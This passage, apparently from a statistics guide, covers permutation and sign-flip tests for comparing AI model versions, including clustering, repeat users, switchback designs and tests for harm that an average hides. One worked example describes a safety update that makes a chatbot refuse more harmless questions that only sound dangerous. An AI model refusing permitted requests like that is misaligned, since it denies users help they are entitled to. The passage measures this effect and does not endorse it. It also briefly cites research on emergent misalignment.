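- When the two scores in a pair were interchangeable, the permutation test's false-positive rate was at most 5.6% with seven pairs and very close to 5% with ten.
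- Munzel's test rejected too often when the scores were negatively correlated and too rarely when they were positively correlated. With seven pairs and a strong positive correlation, it never rejected.
- When the two distributions differed in spread or shape, the permutation test rejected slightly too often with seven pairs and was accurate with ten.
- For a true chance of 0.8 and ten pairs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with the permutation method and 91.1% with Munzel's.

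Two versions of a model usually score low on the same prompts, so their scores are positively correlated, which gives the permutation method an advantage in very small evaluations. But the tested distributions that differed in spread or shape were mostly bell curves and mixtures of them, and none included a rare, very large loss.

### Missing answers

Sometimes a prompt has an answer from only one version, for example because a log file is damaged. The usual paired test drops such prompts. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* and *Don't Drop the Singletons* keep them by swapping version labels within complete pairs and reshuffling labels among the unpaired answers. In a simulation in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, with 50 pairs and 30% of outcomes missing, this raised power from 61% to 71%. The gain is smaller when the two versions' scores are strongly correlated. With 30% missing, using the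 unpaired answers reduces the variance by 24% at a correlation of 0.25, the value in the simulation, but by only 8% at 0.8.

The method assumes that missing answers have nothing to do with the version or the outcome. If the new version times out on difficult prompts, the analyst should score those answers as failures instead of treating them as missing.

### How AI researchers use sign flips

Several AI papers from 2026 use sign-flip tests but describe the underlying assumption differently. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents configure software environments, accurately states the assumption that the two models' labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. The paper flips the sign for each family of related tasks as a whole. Its 14 families allow 16,384 sign patterns, of which 24 gave a difference at least as large as the one observed between Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite,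 so p = 0.0015. Individual tasks pass or fail, but a family's total can take many values, so the exactness result for pass-or-fail prompts does not apply here.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. It also makes the symmetry assumption, treating the sign of each difference as arbitrary under the null. When few rearrangements are possible, the paper relies mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and treats the permutation test as supporting evidence.

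*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares people's stances after a belief update with the stances that six language models simulated for them. The paper says that the test assumes only that the human and simulated stances are exchangeable within a pair, and that none of the paper's comparisons assumes equal variances. These statements conflict, because exchangeable stances have the same distribution and therefore the same variance. Exchangeability is thus a stronger assumption than the paper suggests, although in practice unequal variances do no harm if the differences are symmetric or the sample is large.

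*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares OutFormer, a model that finds unusual rows in tables, with 11 other methods on 57 data sets. The scores were graded, so the paired permutation test is exact only if the two methods are interchangeable on every data set. The test gave p-values of at most 0.05 against eight methods and between 0.06 and 0.12 against the other three, although the paper describes OutFormer as significantly better than all 11 on this benchmark.

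*Measured or Real?* (2026) uses sign flips to check a separate procedure that declares a winner between two models. Flipping the sign of each question's gap at random makes the true gap zero, so any declared winner is a false positive. The procedure produced 2 false winners in 21,000 trials on the ARC benchmark and similarly few on three others. But random flipping also makes the gaps symmetric, so this check cannot reveal errors caused by a mix of many small gains and a few large losses.

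*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two formats for giving AI models feedback on code. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each format, and the test used the difference in the share of correct runs on each task. The null hypothesis was that this difference averages zero over the population of tasks. That does not imply that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, but Lamberti says it does, and concludes that the test remains valid for such data because it assumes only this symmetry.

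A mean of zero does not imply symmetry, even when scores are shares of 13 runs. Suppose that, in the population, the new format gains one correct run on 12 out of every 13 tasks and loses 12 correct runs on the remaining one. The average effect is zero. A sample of 36 tasks has a 5.6% chance of containing no large loss and a 16.8% chance of containing exactly one. The test rejects in both cases, with a p-value of 0.045 in the second, so it would wrongly favour the new format about 22% of the time. Lamberti also applied Holm's correction across the seven models, whose strictest threshold is 0.7%. Even at that threshold, the test would reject whenever the sample contained no large loss, which happens 5.6% of the time.

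Lamberti repeated each test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but it also assumes symmetric differences. In the sample with one large loss, it would give an even smaller p-value because it replaces the size of the loss with a rank.

The p-values are correct for the narrower claim that the format makes no difference on any task. Lamberti states this null hypothesis explicitly for a separate test of total token counts. The counterexample doesn't show that any of the paper's findings are wrong, because that depends on how the effects vary across the actual population of tasks. But in some of the paper's follow-up comparisons, one model improved on 9 of 18 tasks and did not change on the others. The sign-flip p-value is then 2/2⁹, or 0.004, however small the improvements are. A statistical model of the individual runs did not confirm these effects, and Lamberti concludes that the evidence for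 them is not strong.

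## Grouped prompts, repeat users and prompt wordings

A new model version may be better at some types of task and worse at others. Suppose an evaluation has 20 task types with 50 prompts each. If the new version is good at one type, most of that type's 50 score differences will be above average, so they give less information about the average effect than 50 unrelated prompts would. A test that treats all 1,000 prompts as independent can reject the hypothesis of zero average effect more than 40% of the time when it is true.

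### Why differences within a task type are correlated

Write the difference between the versions on prompt i of type j as

dᵢⱼ = τ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here τ is the average effect across all types, aⱼ is the gap between type j's own average effect and τ, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation between prompts. Two prompts of the same type share aⱼ, so their differences have a correlation of

ρ = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e)).

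The correlation ρ between differences on prompts of the same type is about 0.1 if single differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the types' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.16. With m prompts per type, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts built from templates and paraphrases.

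For 20 types of 50 prompts with a within-type correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the true standard error is √5.9, or 2.4, times the naive one. A prompt-level 5% test rejects when the mean is more than 1.96 naive standard errors from zero. That is 0.81 true standard errors, so the test rejects about 42% of the time when the average effect is zero. The table shows how the rejection rate depends on the number of types at the same correlation.

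| Task types | Prompts per type | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts | False-positive rate of a prompt-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 | 42% |
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |

Writing ten times as many prompts for the same 20 types adds little information and makes false positives much more common. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling the rows shows how the score would change with more variations on those nine sentences, which isn't useful to know.

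Miller found that allowing for groups raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, and from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. The increase may be smaller when comparing two versions, because subtracting their scores removes the difficulty shared by questions about the same passage. The remaining correlation comes mainly from effects that vary between passages.

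A standard error that allows unequal variances but ignores the groups doesn't help, because it adds up the squared deviations of individual prompts and leaves out the products of deviations for pairs of prompts of the same type. Those products are positive on average when effects vary by type. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, warn that ordinary and heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors are invalid for clustered data.

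All this assumes that the 20 types represent a wider set. If the company cares only about these 20, the aⱼ are fixed numbers and add no uncertainty. The prompt-level test is then slightly conservative, rejecting about 4% of the time. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives the general rule that standard errors need adjusting if the clusters are a sample from a larger population, or if the experimenter assigned treatments by cluster. Correlation in the data is not by itself a reason to adjust.

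### Flipping whole clusters

The solution is to add up the differences within each type and run the sign-flip test on the 20 totals. All the differences for a type then change sign together, so the flipped means have the right variance. If the types' average effects and the remaining variation are both normally distributed, the totals are symmetric around zero under the average null, so the test is exact.

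Rare, large losses can still cause false positives, as they do when the analyst flips individual prompts. If the new version performs much worse on 5% of task types, a sample of 20 types has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Flipping whole clusters also limits how small the p-value can be, as in the earlier example with five templates. With q clusters, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^q, however many prompts each cluster contains:

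| Clusters | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

A two-sided 5% test needs at least six clusters, and with six it rejects only if all the cluster totals have the same sign. If each cluster has a 90% chance of favouring the new version, all six favour it only 53% of the time.

A live test that assigns whole clusters has a similar limit. With six customer teams in equal arms, the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10, as it was for six users. With eight teams, it is 0.029.

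The evaluation library *evalci* (2026) instead uses a bootstrap that correctly resamples whole clusters. But bootstraps and clustered standard errors need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 and gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters.

### A benchmark with 14 task families

The 14 task families in *FDE-Bench*, the deployment benchmark described earlier, contain 3 to 18 tasks each. A test that flips whole families cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.00012. The table groups the families by area and shows how many tasks three of the models solved.

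| Area | Tasks | Gemini-3.6-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Claude-Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging software in containers | 49 | 36 | 24 | 38 |
| Running and connecting services | 48 | 35 | 30 | 33 |
| Health monitoring | 34 | 28 | 17 | 27 |
| All three together | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 136 | 102 | 72 | 99 |

Gemini-3.6-Flash leads Flash-Lite in every area, by between 10 percentage points (running services) and 40 (the five combined tasks). This comparison gave the p-value of 0.0015 mentioned earlier. Gemini-3.6-Flash leads Claude-Sonnet-5 by only three tasks overall and trails it on containers. In this second comparison, 9,728 of the 16,384 sign patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.59.

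Larger families have more influence on the result. If the effect varied mainly between families, the 14 families would provide about as much information as 12 of equal size. The benchmark's confidence intervals for each model's success rate treat all 136 tasks as independent, so they are probably too narrow for conclusions about other kinds of deployment task.

### Different wordings of one message

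Several wordings of a prompt can also form clusters. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied surveys in which language models play imaginary consumers. They created 100 personas, each with an age, gender, occupation, income level and marital status. The model read a customer's request for sneakers or boots and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether its persona would be interested in the product. The study used 50 wordings of the sneaker message, 25 of the boot message, and ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

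Helm and Priebe measured false positives by splitting the 50 wordings into two halves and comparing sneakers with sneakers. They applied the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treat the personas as independent. At a nominal level of 5%, both tests rejected more than 80% of the time in some settings. With 50 personas, five wordings on each side and five answers to each, the sign test rejected between 35% and 71% of the time for the nine models that did not always answer yes.

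All the personas see the same wordings. If one half happens to contain several phrases that make a model say no, nearly every persona will seem to prefer the other half. Adding more personas repeats this chance difference and makes it look more convincing.

Helm and Priebe's test pairs each wording of one message with a wording of the other. For each pair, it averages the difference in "yes" rates over the personas, then flips the signs of these averages. In the same setting, with 50 personas and five wordings, it rejected the null hypothesis between 2% and 7% of the time.

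The paper's proof that the test is exact covers only the sharp null. The stated hypothesis is that the average preference is zero, but the proof assumes that, in every pair of wordings, each persona is equally likely to say yes to either message. If preferences vary between pairs but average zero, a sample that misses a few large losses can again produce a false positive.

There is also a mismatch between their statistical model and their experiment. For persona i and wording j, the model is

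log-odds of yes to A = cᵢ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ,
log-odds of yes to B = cᵢ + β + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here cᵢ is the persona's general tendency to say yes, uⱼ is a shift that the wording causes in all personas, εᵢⱼ is a further shift for one persona, and β is the effect of the message. Both messages have the same uⱼ and εᵢⱼ, so if β is zero, the two probabilities are identical. The personas' differences are then independent given these probabilities, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The sign test would therefore be exact after dropping ties, which contradicts Helm and Priebe's theorem that the test always rejects too often when personas share wording shifts.

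In the actual experiment, the two sides had different wordings, so the shifts did not cancel. A model with a separate shift for each message would explain the false positives. The wording-level test would still be exact in the sneaker comparison, because both halves come from the same list, so swapping them changes nothing on average.

If the two lists of wordings are separate, the pairing is arbitrary, and an analyst can reshuffle the wordings between the messages instead of flipping signs within pairs. With five wordings per message, there are 252 relabellings rather than 32 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value falls from 0.0625 to 0.008.

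The limit on p-values also contradicts Helm and Priebe's third theorem. They claim that for any fixed number of wordings, even one, the test becomes certain to detect a real effect as the number of personas grows. But with one wording the p-value is always 1, and with five it can't fall below 0.0625. In the proof, they assume that fewer than 5% of the sign patterns give a mean as extreme as the real one, which requires at least six wordings.

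Yet Helm and Priebe report power of up to 67% with five wordings. Random sign patterns can give an estimated p-value below 0.05 by chance, especially because their formula is b/B, without the added 1. But with 1,000 patterns, this would happen only about 6% of the time even if all five differences agreed in direction. That is too rarely to explain the reported power, so the 67% figure is not a good guide for planning.

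The advice to spend a budget on more wordings instead of more answers per wording is still sound. With 50 personas and 100 answers per persona to each message, going from five wordings to 20 raised the power from 29% to 90% for Qwen3-32B. Some of that increase may come from avoiding the limit on p-values, but averaging over more wordings also reduces the uncertainty they cause.

An analyst can give both model versions the same prompt wordings, so any shift that affects the two versions equally cancels out. But the new version's effect may vary by wording. If it does, the wording is the cluster for conclusions about how people phrase requests in general.

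### Few clusters of unequal size

*Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2016) shows that when there are too few clusters to rely on a large sample of cluster totals, having many observations within each cluster can be enough. The analyst estimates the average effect separately in each cluster, then flips the signs of these estimates. Each estimate is approximately normal, and therefore approximately symmetric, around the true effect. The estimates can have very different variances, so the clusters need not be equally large or noisy.

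This argument requires the average effect to be the same in every cluster. Individual effects can vary a lot within a cluster, and can even be skewed, because averaging over many prompts makes the estimate nearly symmetric. But if the new version gains 2 points on coding and loses 2 on translation, adding prompts only makes the estimates of those two effects more precise. The test then depends on whether effects are symmetric across types of prompt.

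An older method applies a t-test to the cluster estimates. Canay and colleagues compared it with the sign-flip test in simulations with 8 or 16 clusters, half of them noisier than the rest. The sign-flip test, with a random tie-break, rejected a true null 5% of the time, while the t-test sometimes rejected it much less often. With 8 clusters, the sign-flip test detected small effects more often when noise was very unequal, but the t-test did slightly better when all clusters were equally noisy.

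In their user's guide, *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, Cai, Canay and colleagues (2021) say the method works with as few as five clusters. At the 5% level, this is true only with the random tie-break. When all five estimates agree in sign, the test rejects with probability 0.05/0.0625, or 80%, so two analysts with the same data could reach different conclusions. Without the tie-break, five clusters are enough for a two-sided test only at levels above 6.25%, such as 10%. Cai and colleagues also prove that studentising the statistic does not change the result and that the confidence intervals have no gaps.

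The method needs an estimate from every cluster. If a live test gives each customer's team only one version, a single team provides no comparison. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) merges clusters until each one contains a comparison, for example by joining a team on the new version with a team on the old one. Ten teams would then become five pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would again be 0.0625. Reshuffling the teams between the arms avoids this limit.

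Reshuffling can also give the wrong false-positive rate when clusters differ in size and the treated ones are unusually small or large. MacKinnon and Webb simulated 40 clusters with between 32 and 246 observations each and treated between one and eight of them. A permutation test of the estimated effect had the correct false-positive rate when they chose the treated clusters at random. It rejected too often when the treated clusters came from the ten smallest and too rarely when they came from the ten largest. This happens because smaller clusters give noisier estimates, and reshuffling compares the actual estimate with estimates from clusters of every size.

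A company that deliberately starts with small customers should therefore expect too many false positives. Random selection makes the false positive rate correct on average over all possible selections, but MacKinnon and Webb argue that an analyst who can see that the treated clusters are small should account for that.

A conventional t-test with a clustered standard error does much worse. It can reject more than 80% of the time when only one cluster is treated, and in the simulations with 40 clusters it still rejected at least 8.5% of the time when eight were treated. With a single treated cluster, the model fits that cluster's average exactly, so the standard error leaves out most of the uncertainty about that average.

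MacKinnon and Webb also tried reshuffling the clusters and recomputing a clustered t statistic each time. This test usually had a more accurate false-positive rate than one that recomputed only the estimate, but it had less power. It was conservative with two or more treated clusters and equal error variances, and still unreliable with one treated cluster.

### Users who send many requests

In most live tests, the company assigns each user to a version once, and the user then sends many requests. *GYROval* quotes the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating such repeated measurements as independent.

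The damage depends on how unevenly people use the product. Suppose 1,000 users send 20,000 requests in total, half the users get each version, and two requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. For users with different numbers of requests mᵢ, the design effect is

1 + (Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ − 1)ρ.

| Use of the product | Design effect | False-positive rate of a request-level test |
|---|---|---|
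| Every user sends 20 requests | 6.7 | 45% |
| 900 users send 5 requests and 100 send 155 | 37 | 75% |

In the uneven case, the 20,000 requests provide as much information as about 540 independent ones, which is fewer than the number of users.

The analyst should reshuffle users, as described earlier, but the standard error also has to fit the outcome. For an average over users, it comes from the users' own means. For an average over requests, let Tᵢ be the sum of user i's scores and r the average score per request in that user's arm. The squared standard error of r is approximately

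Σ(Tᵢ − r mᵢ)² / (Σmᵢ)²,

where both sums run over the users in the arm. The studentised test divides the difference between the two arms' averages by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and recomputes everything after each reshuffle. With a few very heavy users, even a test like this can be unreliable, because the large-sample theory needs many users who matter.

A company can instead choose a version at random for every request. Reshuffling requests is then exact for the sharp null, provided one answer does not affect the next, but not for the average effect on a wider population of users. Suppose 100 users send 100 requests each, scores have a variance of 1, and the effect of the new version varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5. The request-level standard error is 0.020, but it rises to 0.054 when the sampling of users is included. The test would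 therefore reject a true null of zero average effect about 46% of the time. Computing the difference between versions for each user and randomly flipping the signs of these differences avoids this problem.

### Versions that take turns

Users sometimes affect one another, for example when they work in a shared document or compete for the same servers. A company can then run a switchback experiment, giving everyone the same version for a block of time and choosing the version for each block at random.

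*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests. The company divides the requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and chooses a fare for each block, so there are only 20 independent assignments. The fare in one block can also affect the next, because it changes where the drivers are. Similarly, in an AI product, a conversation that began under the old version may continue under the new one.

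Liu and Zhong's test allows for such carryover if it ends within a known number of requests, and if future assignments do not affect current outcomes:

1. Before the experiment, join neighbouring blocks into sections that are longer than the carryover.
2. Afterwards, keep only the sections that had one version throughout.
3. Drop the requests at the start of each section that the previous section could have affected.
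4. Reassign whole sections between the versions, using the original assignment probabilities, and compare the results with the real one.

The test is exact for the hypothesis that each remaining request would have the same outcome whether the company had always used the new version or always used the old one. The usual sharp null hypothesis is stronger because it also requires the same outcome under every mixture of the two. In Liu and Zhong's simulations, a test of that stronger hypothesis could reject too often when their own null hypothesis was true.

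Long sections can leave too few usable observations for a test to reject. Suppose the ride-hailing company joins its 20 blocks into ten pairs. A pair is usable only if it has the same fare throughout, which has a 50% chance of happening. A one-sided 5% test needs at least five usable pairs, and the company has a 62% chance of getting them. A two-sided test needs six, which lowers the chance to 38%. If carryover lasts only 200 requests, the company can instead use single blocks, drop the first 200 requests from each, and keep all 20 assignments. In one of Liu and Zhong's designs, with 300 blocks and a carryover of 5,000 requests, a one-sided test would have no chance of rejecting in 98% of experiments.

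Liu and Zhong use a studentised test for the average effect. When effects vary between blocks, this test is valid only as the number of blocks grows. It can also have very little power unless the analyst first centres the outcomes. Suppose 20 blocks have average ratings of about 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each block has an equal chance of getting either version. The standard error of their estimator is then about 1.8 points. Subtracting 4, a value chosen in advance, from every rating reduces the standard error to about 0.09.

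Liu and Zhong also provide a test for carryover beyond a given length. The test may lack power, so failing to reject does not show that carryover has ended. They advise fixing the length before the main analysis, since their guarantees do not cover a length chosen from the same outcomes.

### Prompts scored by several judges

Groups can also cross. If five judges, human or AI, score both versions on each of 200 prompts, every difference belongs to one prompt and one judge. Some prompts favour the new version with every judge, and some judges favour it on every prompt. For a conclusion about new prompts and new judges, the variance of the mean has three parts:

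| Source of variation in the differences | Standard deviation | Number averaged over | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.5 | 200 | 0.00125 |
| Judges | 0.1 | 5 | 0.00200 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.00025 |
| Total | | | 0.00350 |

The judges differ much less than the prompts, but they contribute the most uncertainty because there are only five. Flipping the signs of whole prompts gives a variance of only 0.00151, and the test rejects about 20% of the time when the average effect is zero. Flipping whole judges can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. If the conclusion is only about these five judges, flipping prompts is the right test.

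The standard formula for crossed groups adds the variances computed from prompt totals and from judge totals, then subtracts the variance for independent scores. On average this gives 0.00151 + 0.00250 − 0.00051 = 0.00350, which is correct. But the estimate from judges depends on only five numbers. In *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026) point out that the theory behind such formulas needs many groups in both directions, and that the formulas can produce invalid variance estimates when groups are few or unbalanced.

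Guo and colleagues propose a permutation test that reorders whole rows and whole columns of the table of scores. The test is valid with any number of groups if this reordering leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged, and they extend it to some cases with unequal variances. But reordering a complete table of differences does not change its mean, so the test cannot assess the average effect when every judge scores both versions on every prompt. It can help when each judge sees only one version's answer to each prompt, with the version varying from cell to cell.

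The wordings and personas in Helm and Priebe's surveys are crossed in the same way. Their test flips wordings but treats the personas as fixed. If some personas strongly prefer boots and others sneakers, the average over ten personas may differ from the average over a wider population, and the p-value will not reflect this. Comparing sneakers with sneakers could not reveal the problem, because the personas' tastes in footwear did not affect the difference. An analyst who wants to generalize to new consumers as well as new wordings needs enough personas and enough wordings.

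## Testing for harm that an average can hide

A safety update can make a chatbot refuse more dangerous requests and also more harmless ones. Suppose a company gives both versions the same 200 prompts, 50 of each of four types, and marks every answer right or wrong, counting a refusal as right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one. The new version fixes 24 answers and breaks 24 others. The average change is zero, and McNemar's exact test correctly gives a p-value of 1. But nearly two-thirds of the fixes are on dangerous requests, while most of the new mistakes are on harmless questions and coding tasks.

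A larger sample doesn't help if the effects cancel. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation for FairMedAgent, their tool for checking whether a medical AI agent acts differently when only the description of the patient's background changes. Each simulated case had one yes-or-no action under each of two descriptions. The table shows how often McNemar's test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level in 2,000 simulations.

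| Cases | No effect | +10 points in every case | +10 points in half, −10 in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detects a uniform change of ten points but almost never detects changes of the same size in opposite directions.

Real changes can also cancel out in an average. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, the rewrite for GPT-4o-mini fixed 8 answers and broke 9, and the one for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed 7 and broke 6. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net change.

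### Subgroups chosen in advance

If the company knows which groups it is worried about, it can test each of them. But four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The maximum-statistic correction, which *PERMUTOOLS* (2024) describes, keeps this overall chance at 5%. With studentised differences, it works like this:

1. Define the groups using information that the version cannot affect, such as the type of prompt or the user's language.
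2. Compute the studentised difference t in each group.
3. Reshuffle the labels within every group, or flip signs if the prompts are shared. Recompute every t and record only the largest |t|.
4. Repeat B times. A group's adjusted p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of reshuffles whose largest |t| is at least as large as that group's own |t|.

Studentising puts the groups on a common scale. Without it, a small group with noisy scores would often produce the largest difference and make effects in the other groups harder to detect.

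The results for the safety update are below. The p-values come from all possible sign patterns.

| Prompt type | Fixed | Broken | t | Unadjusted p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 15 | 3 | 3.06 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 1 | 10 | −2.91 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Coding tasks | 1 | 8 | −2.45 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| General questions | 7 | 3 | 1.27 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

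For the harmless questions, the chances that |t| reaches 2.91 after random flipping are 0.0075, 0.0117, 0.0039 and 0.0020 in the four groups. The chance that at least one group reaches it is 1 − (0.9925 × 0.9883 × 0.9961 × 0.9980), or 0.025. Bonferroni's correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would give 0.047.

So the update helps with dangerous requests and harms answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The evidence of harm to coding is weaker. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) proposes a more powerful stepwise method. In a stepwise version of this test, the analyst sets aside the two groups with significant results and repeats the correction for the others. This lowers the p-value for coding from 0.099 to 0.060.

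Each prompt here belongs to only one group, so the four results are independent. A live test may compare several outcomes for the same users, such as ratings and refusals. The distribution of the largest |t| then depends on the correlation between these outcomes. If the arms differ in size, reshuffling can change that correlation, and studentising each outcome separately does not correct this.

*Prepivoted Permutation Tests* (Fogarty, 2021) develops a general solution and credits *Multivariate and multiple permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2016) with first applying it to the largest |t|. The test statistic is one minus a bootstrap p-value for the largest |t|, and the analyst recomputes it after every reshuffle. The test has the same guarantees as the studentised test of a single difference, but it takes much more computing because every reshuffle needs its own bootstrap.

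The correction covers only the groups the analyst named in advance. To search for other harmed groups, an analyst can train a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict which users gain and which lose, then measure the effects on the rest. Imai and Li (2025), in *A Comment on "Fisher–Schultz Lecture"*, repeat this with a different part held out each time, so that every user is in the evaluation set once. Their confidence intervals account for the random split and tended to be conservative in simulations. The method needed about a fortieth as much computation as an alternative that splits the data 250 times.

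### Do the effects vary at all?

The chosen groups may not include the users who were harmed. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Randomization inference for treatment effect variation*, test a broader null hypothesis for live experiments, that the new version adds the same amount to every user's outcome. If the analyst knew this amount, a single permutation test would be exact. Since it is unknown, the test tries a range of values:

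1. Compute a 99.9% confidence interval for the average effect and choose a grid of values c within it.
2. For each c, fill in the missing outcomes as if every individual effect were c.
3. Subtract each arm's mean from its outcomes. Then find the largest gap between the arms' cumulative distributions, which give the share of outcomes at or below each value.
4. Reassign the versions many times, recompute this gap, and find the p-value for c.
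5. Report the largest of these p-values plus 0.001.

If the true effect is in the interval, the largest p-value is at least as large as the correct one. The extra 0.001 covers the 0.1% chance that the true effect is outside the interval.

Using only the estimated effect is quicker but can give too many false positives when outcomes are skewed. In one simulated data set, the p-value was 0.16 with the true effect, 0.09 with the estimated effect and 0.17 with the full procedure. The next table gives false-positive rates for nominal 5% tests.

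| Distribution of outcomes | Users | Estimated effect only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Exponential | 100 | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Log-normal | 100 | 15.1% | 4.5% |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 7.0% | 5.0% |

The test needs a fairly large sample. For normally distributed outcomes and effects with a standard deviation a fifth of the old outcomes', it detected the variation 25% of the time with 400 users and 52% with 800.

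The same method can check whether known subgroups explain all the variation by allowing each subgroup its own constant effect. Ding and colleagues applied it to a randomized study of Head Start, a US preschool programme, using data on 3,586 children. The p-value was 0.003 even when they let the effect differ by age, earlier academic skills and whether the child was learning two languages.

A rejection does not show that anyone was harmed, because the effects might all be gains of different sizes. The test also cannot detect effects that leave the shape of the distribution unchanged, such as when a rating of 4 becomes a 6 and a rating of 6 becomes a 4. It is of little use for pass-or-fail outcomes, where a constant effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. Any other average effect already means that effects vary.

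### Why two distributions do not reveal the share harmed

Suppose 70% of users complete a task under each version in a live test. Perhaps the same users succeed both times and nobody is harmed. Or the 30% who fail under the new version might all have succeeded under the old one. The experiment gives the same data in both cases, because each user receives only one version. If m_old and m_new are the two success rates, the share of users for whom the new version turns success into failure lies between

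max(0, m_old − m_new) and min(m_old, 1 − m_new).

Information about users can narrow this range, as in *What's the Harm?* (2022). Suppose the success rate falls from 90% to 50% for half the users and rises from 50% to 90% for the others. Between 40% and 50% of the first half are harmed, and between 0% and 10% of the second. The share of all users harmed is therefore between 20% and 30%, although the overall success rate is still 70% for both versions.

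For ratings, the share harmed is at least the largest value, over all scores y, of

(share of new ratings at or below y) − (share of old ratings at or below y).

In the first section's example, where half the ratings rise from 5 to 7 and half fall from 5 to 3, this difference is 50% at y = 3, so at least half the users are harmed. If instead half the ratings rise from 4 to 6 and half fall from 6 to 4, the two distributions are identical, so the lower bound is zero and no analysis of them can show that anyone was harmed.

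### Counting the users harmed

A permutation test can use such differences to test whether the new version harmed any individual user. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows that many one-sided tests of the sharp null are also valid for a bounded null, under which effects can vary but none is above zero. If higher outcomes are worse, rejecting the bounded null is evidence that the new version harmed at least one user. The result covers the difference in means and common rank statistics, but not the studentised difference, which can fall when one very bad outcome inflates the standard error.

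With a rank statistic, the analyst can also test whether the new version harmed more than h users:

1. Score the outcomes so that higher is worse.
2. Take the h worst outcomes in the new arm and move them to the bottom of the ranking, as if the new version had caused all of the harm in them.
3. Rank all the outcomes, breaking ties at random, and add up the ranks in the new arm.
4. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments whose rank sum is at least as large.
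5. Increase h from zero until the test no longer rejects. This value of h is a lower confidence limit for the number harmed.

To count only users harmed by more than some amount c, the analyst subtracts c from the other outcomes in the new arm before ranking.

Suppose 12 users do a task, six with each version, and everyone using the new version takes longer than everyone using the old one. There are 924 ways to assign six users to each version.

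| h | Rank sum in the new arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 57 | 1/924 = 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 51 | 30/924 = 0.032 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 45 | 182/924 = 0.197 |

At the 5% level, the test rejects h = 0 and h = 1 but not h = 2. The analyst can be 95% confident that the new version slows down at least two of the 12 users, but can't tell which ones. The method assumes that assignment is random and that users do not affect one another. It does not require constant effects or a large sample.

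The analyst can examine every h and every c without further correction. All the limits hold whenever the test does not reject the true list of individual effects, which happens at least 95% of the time.

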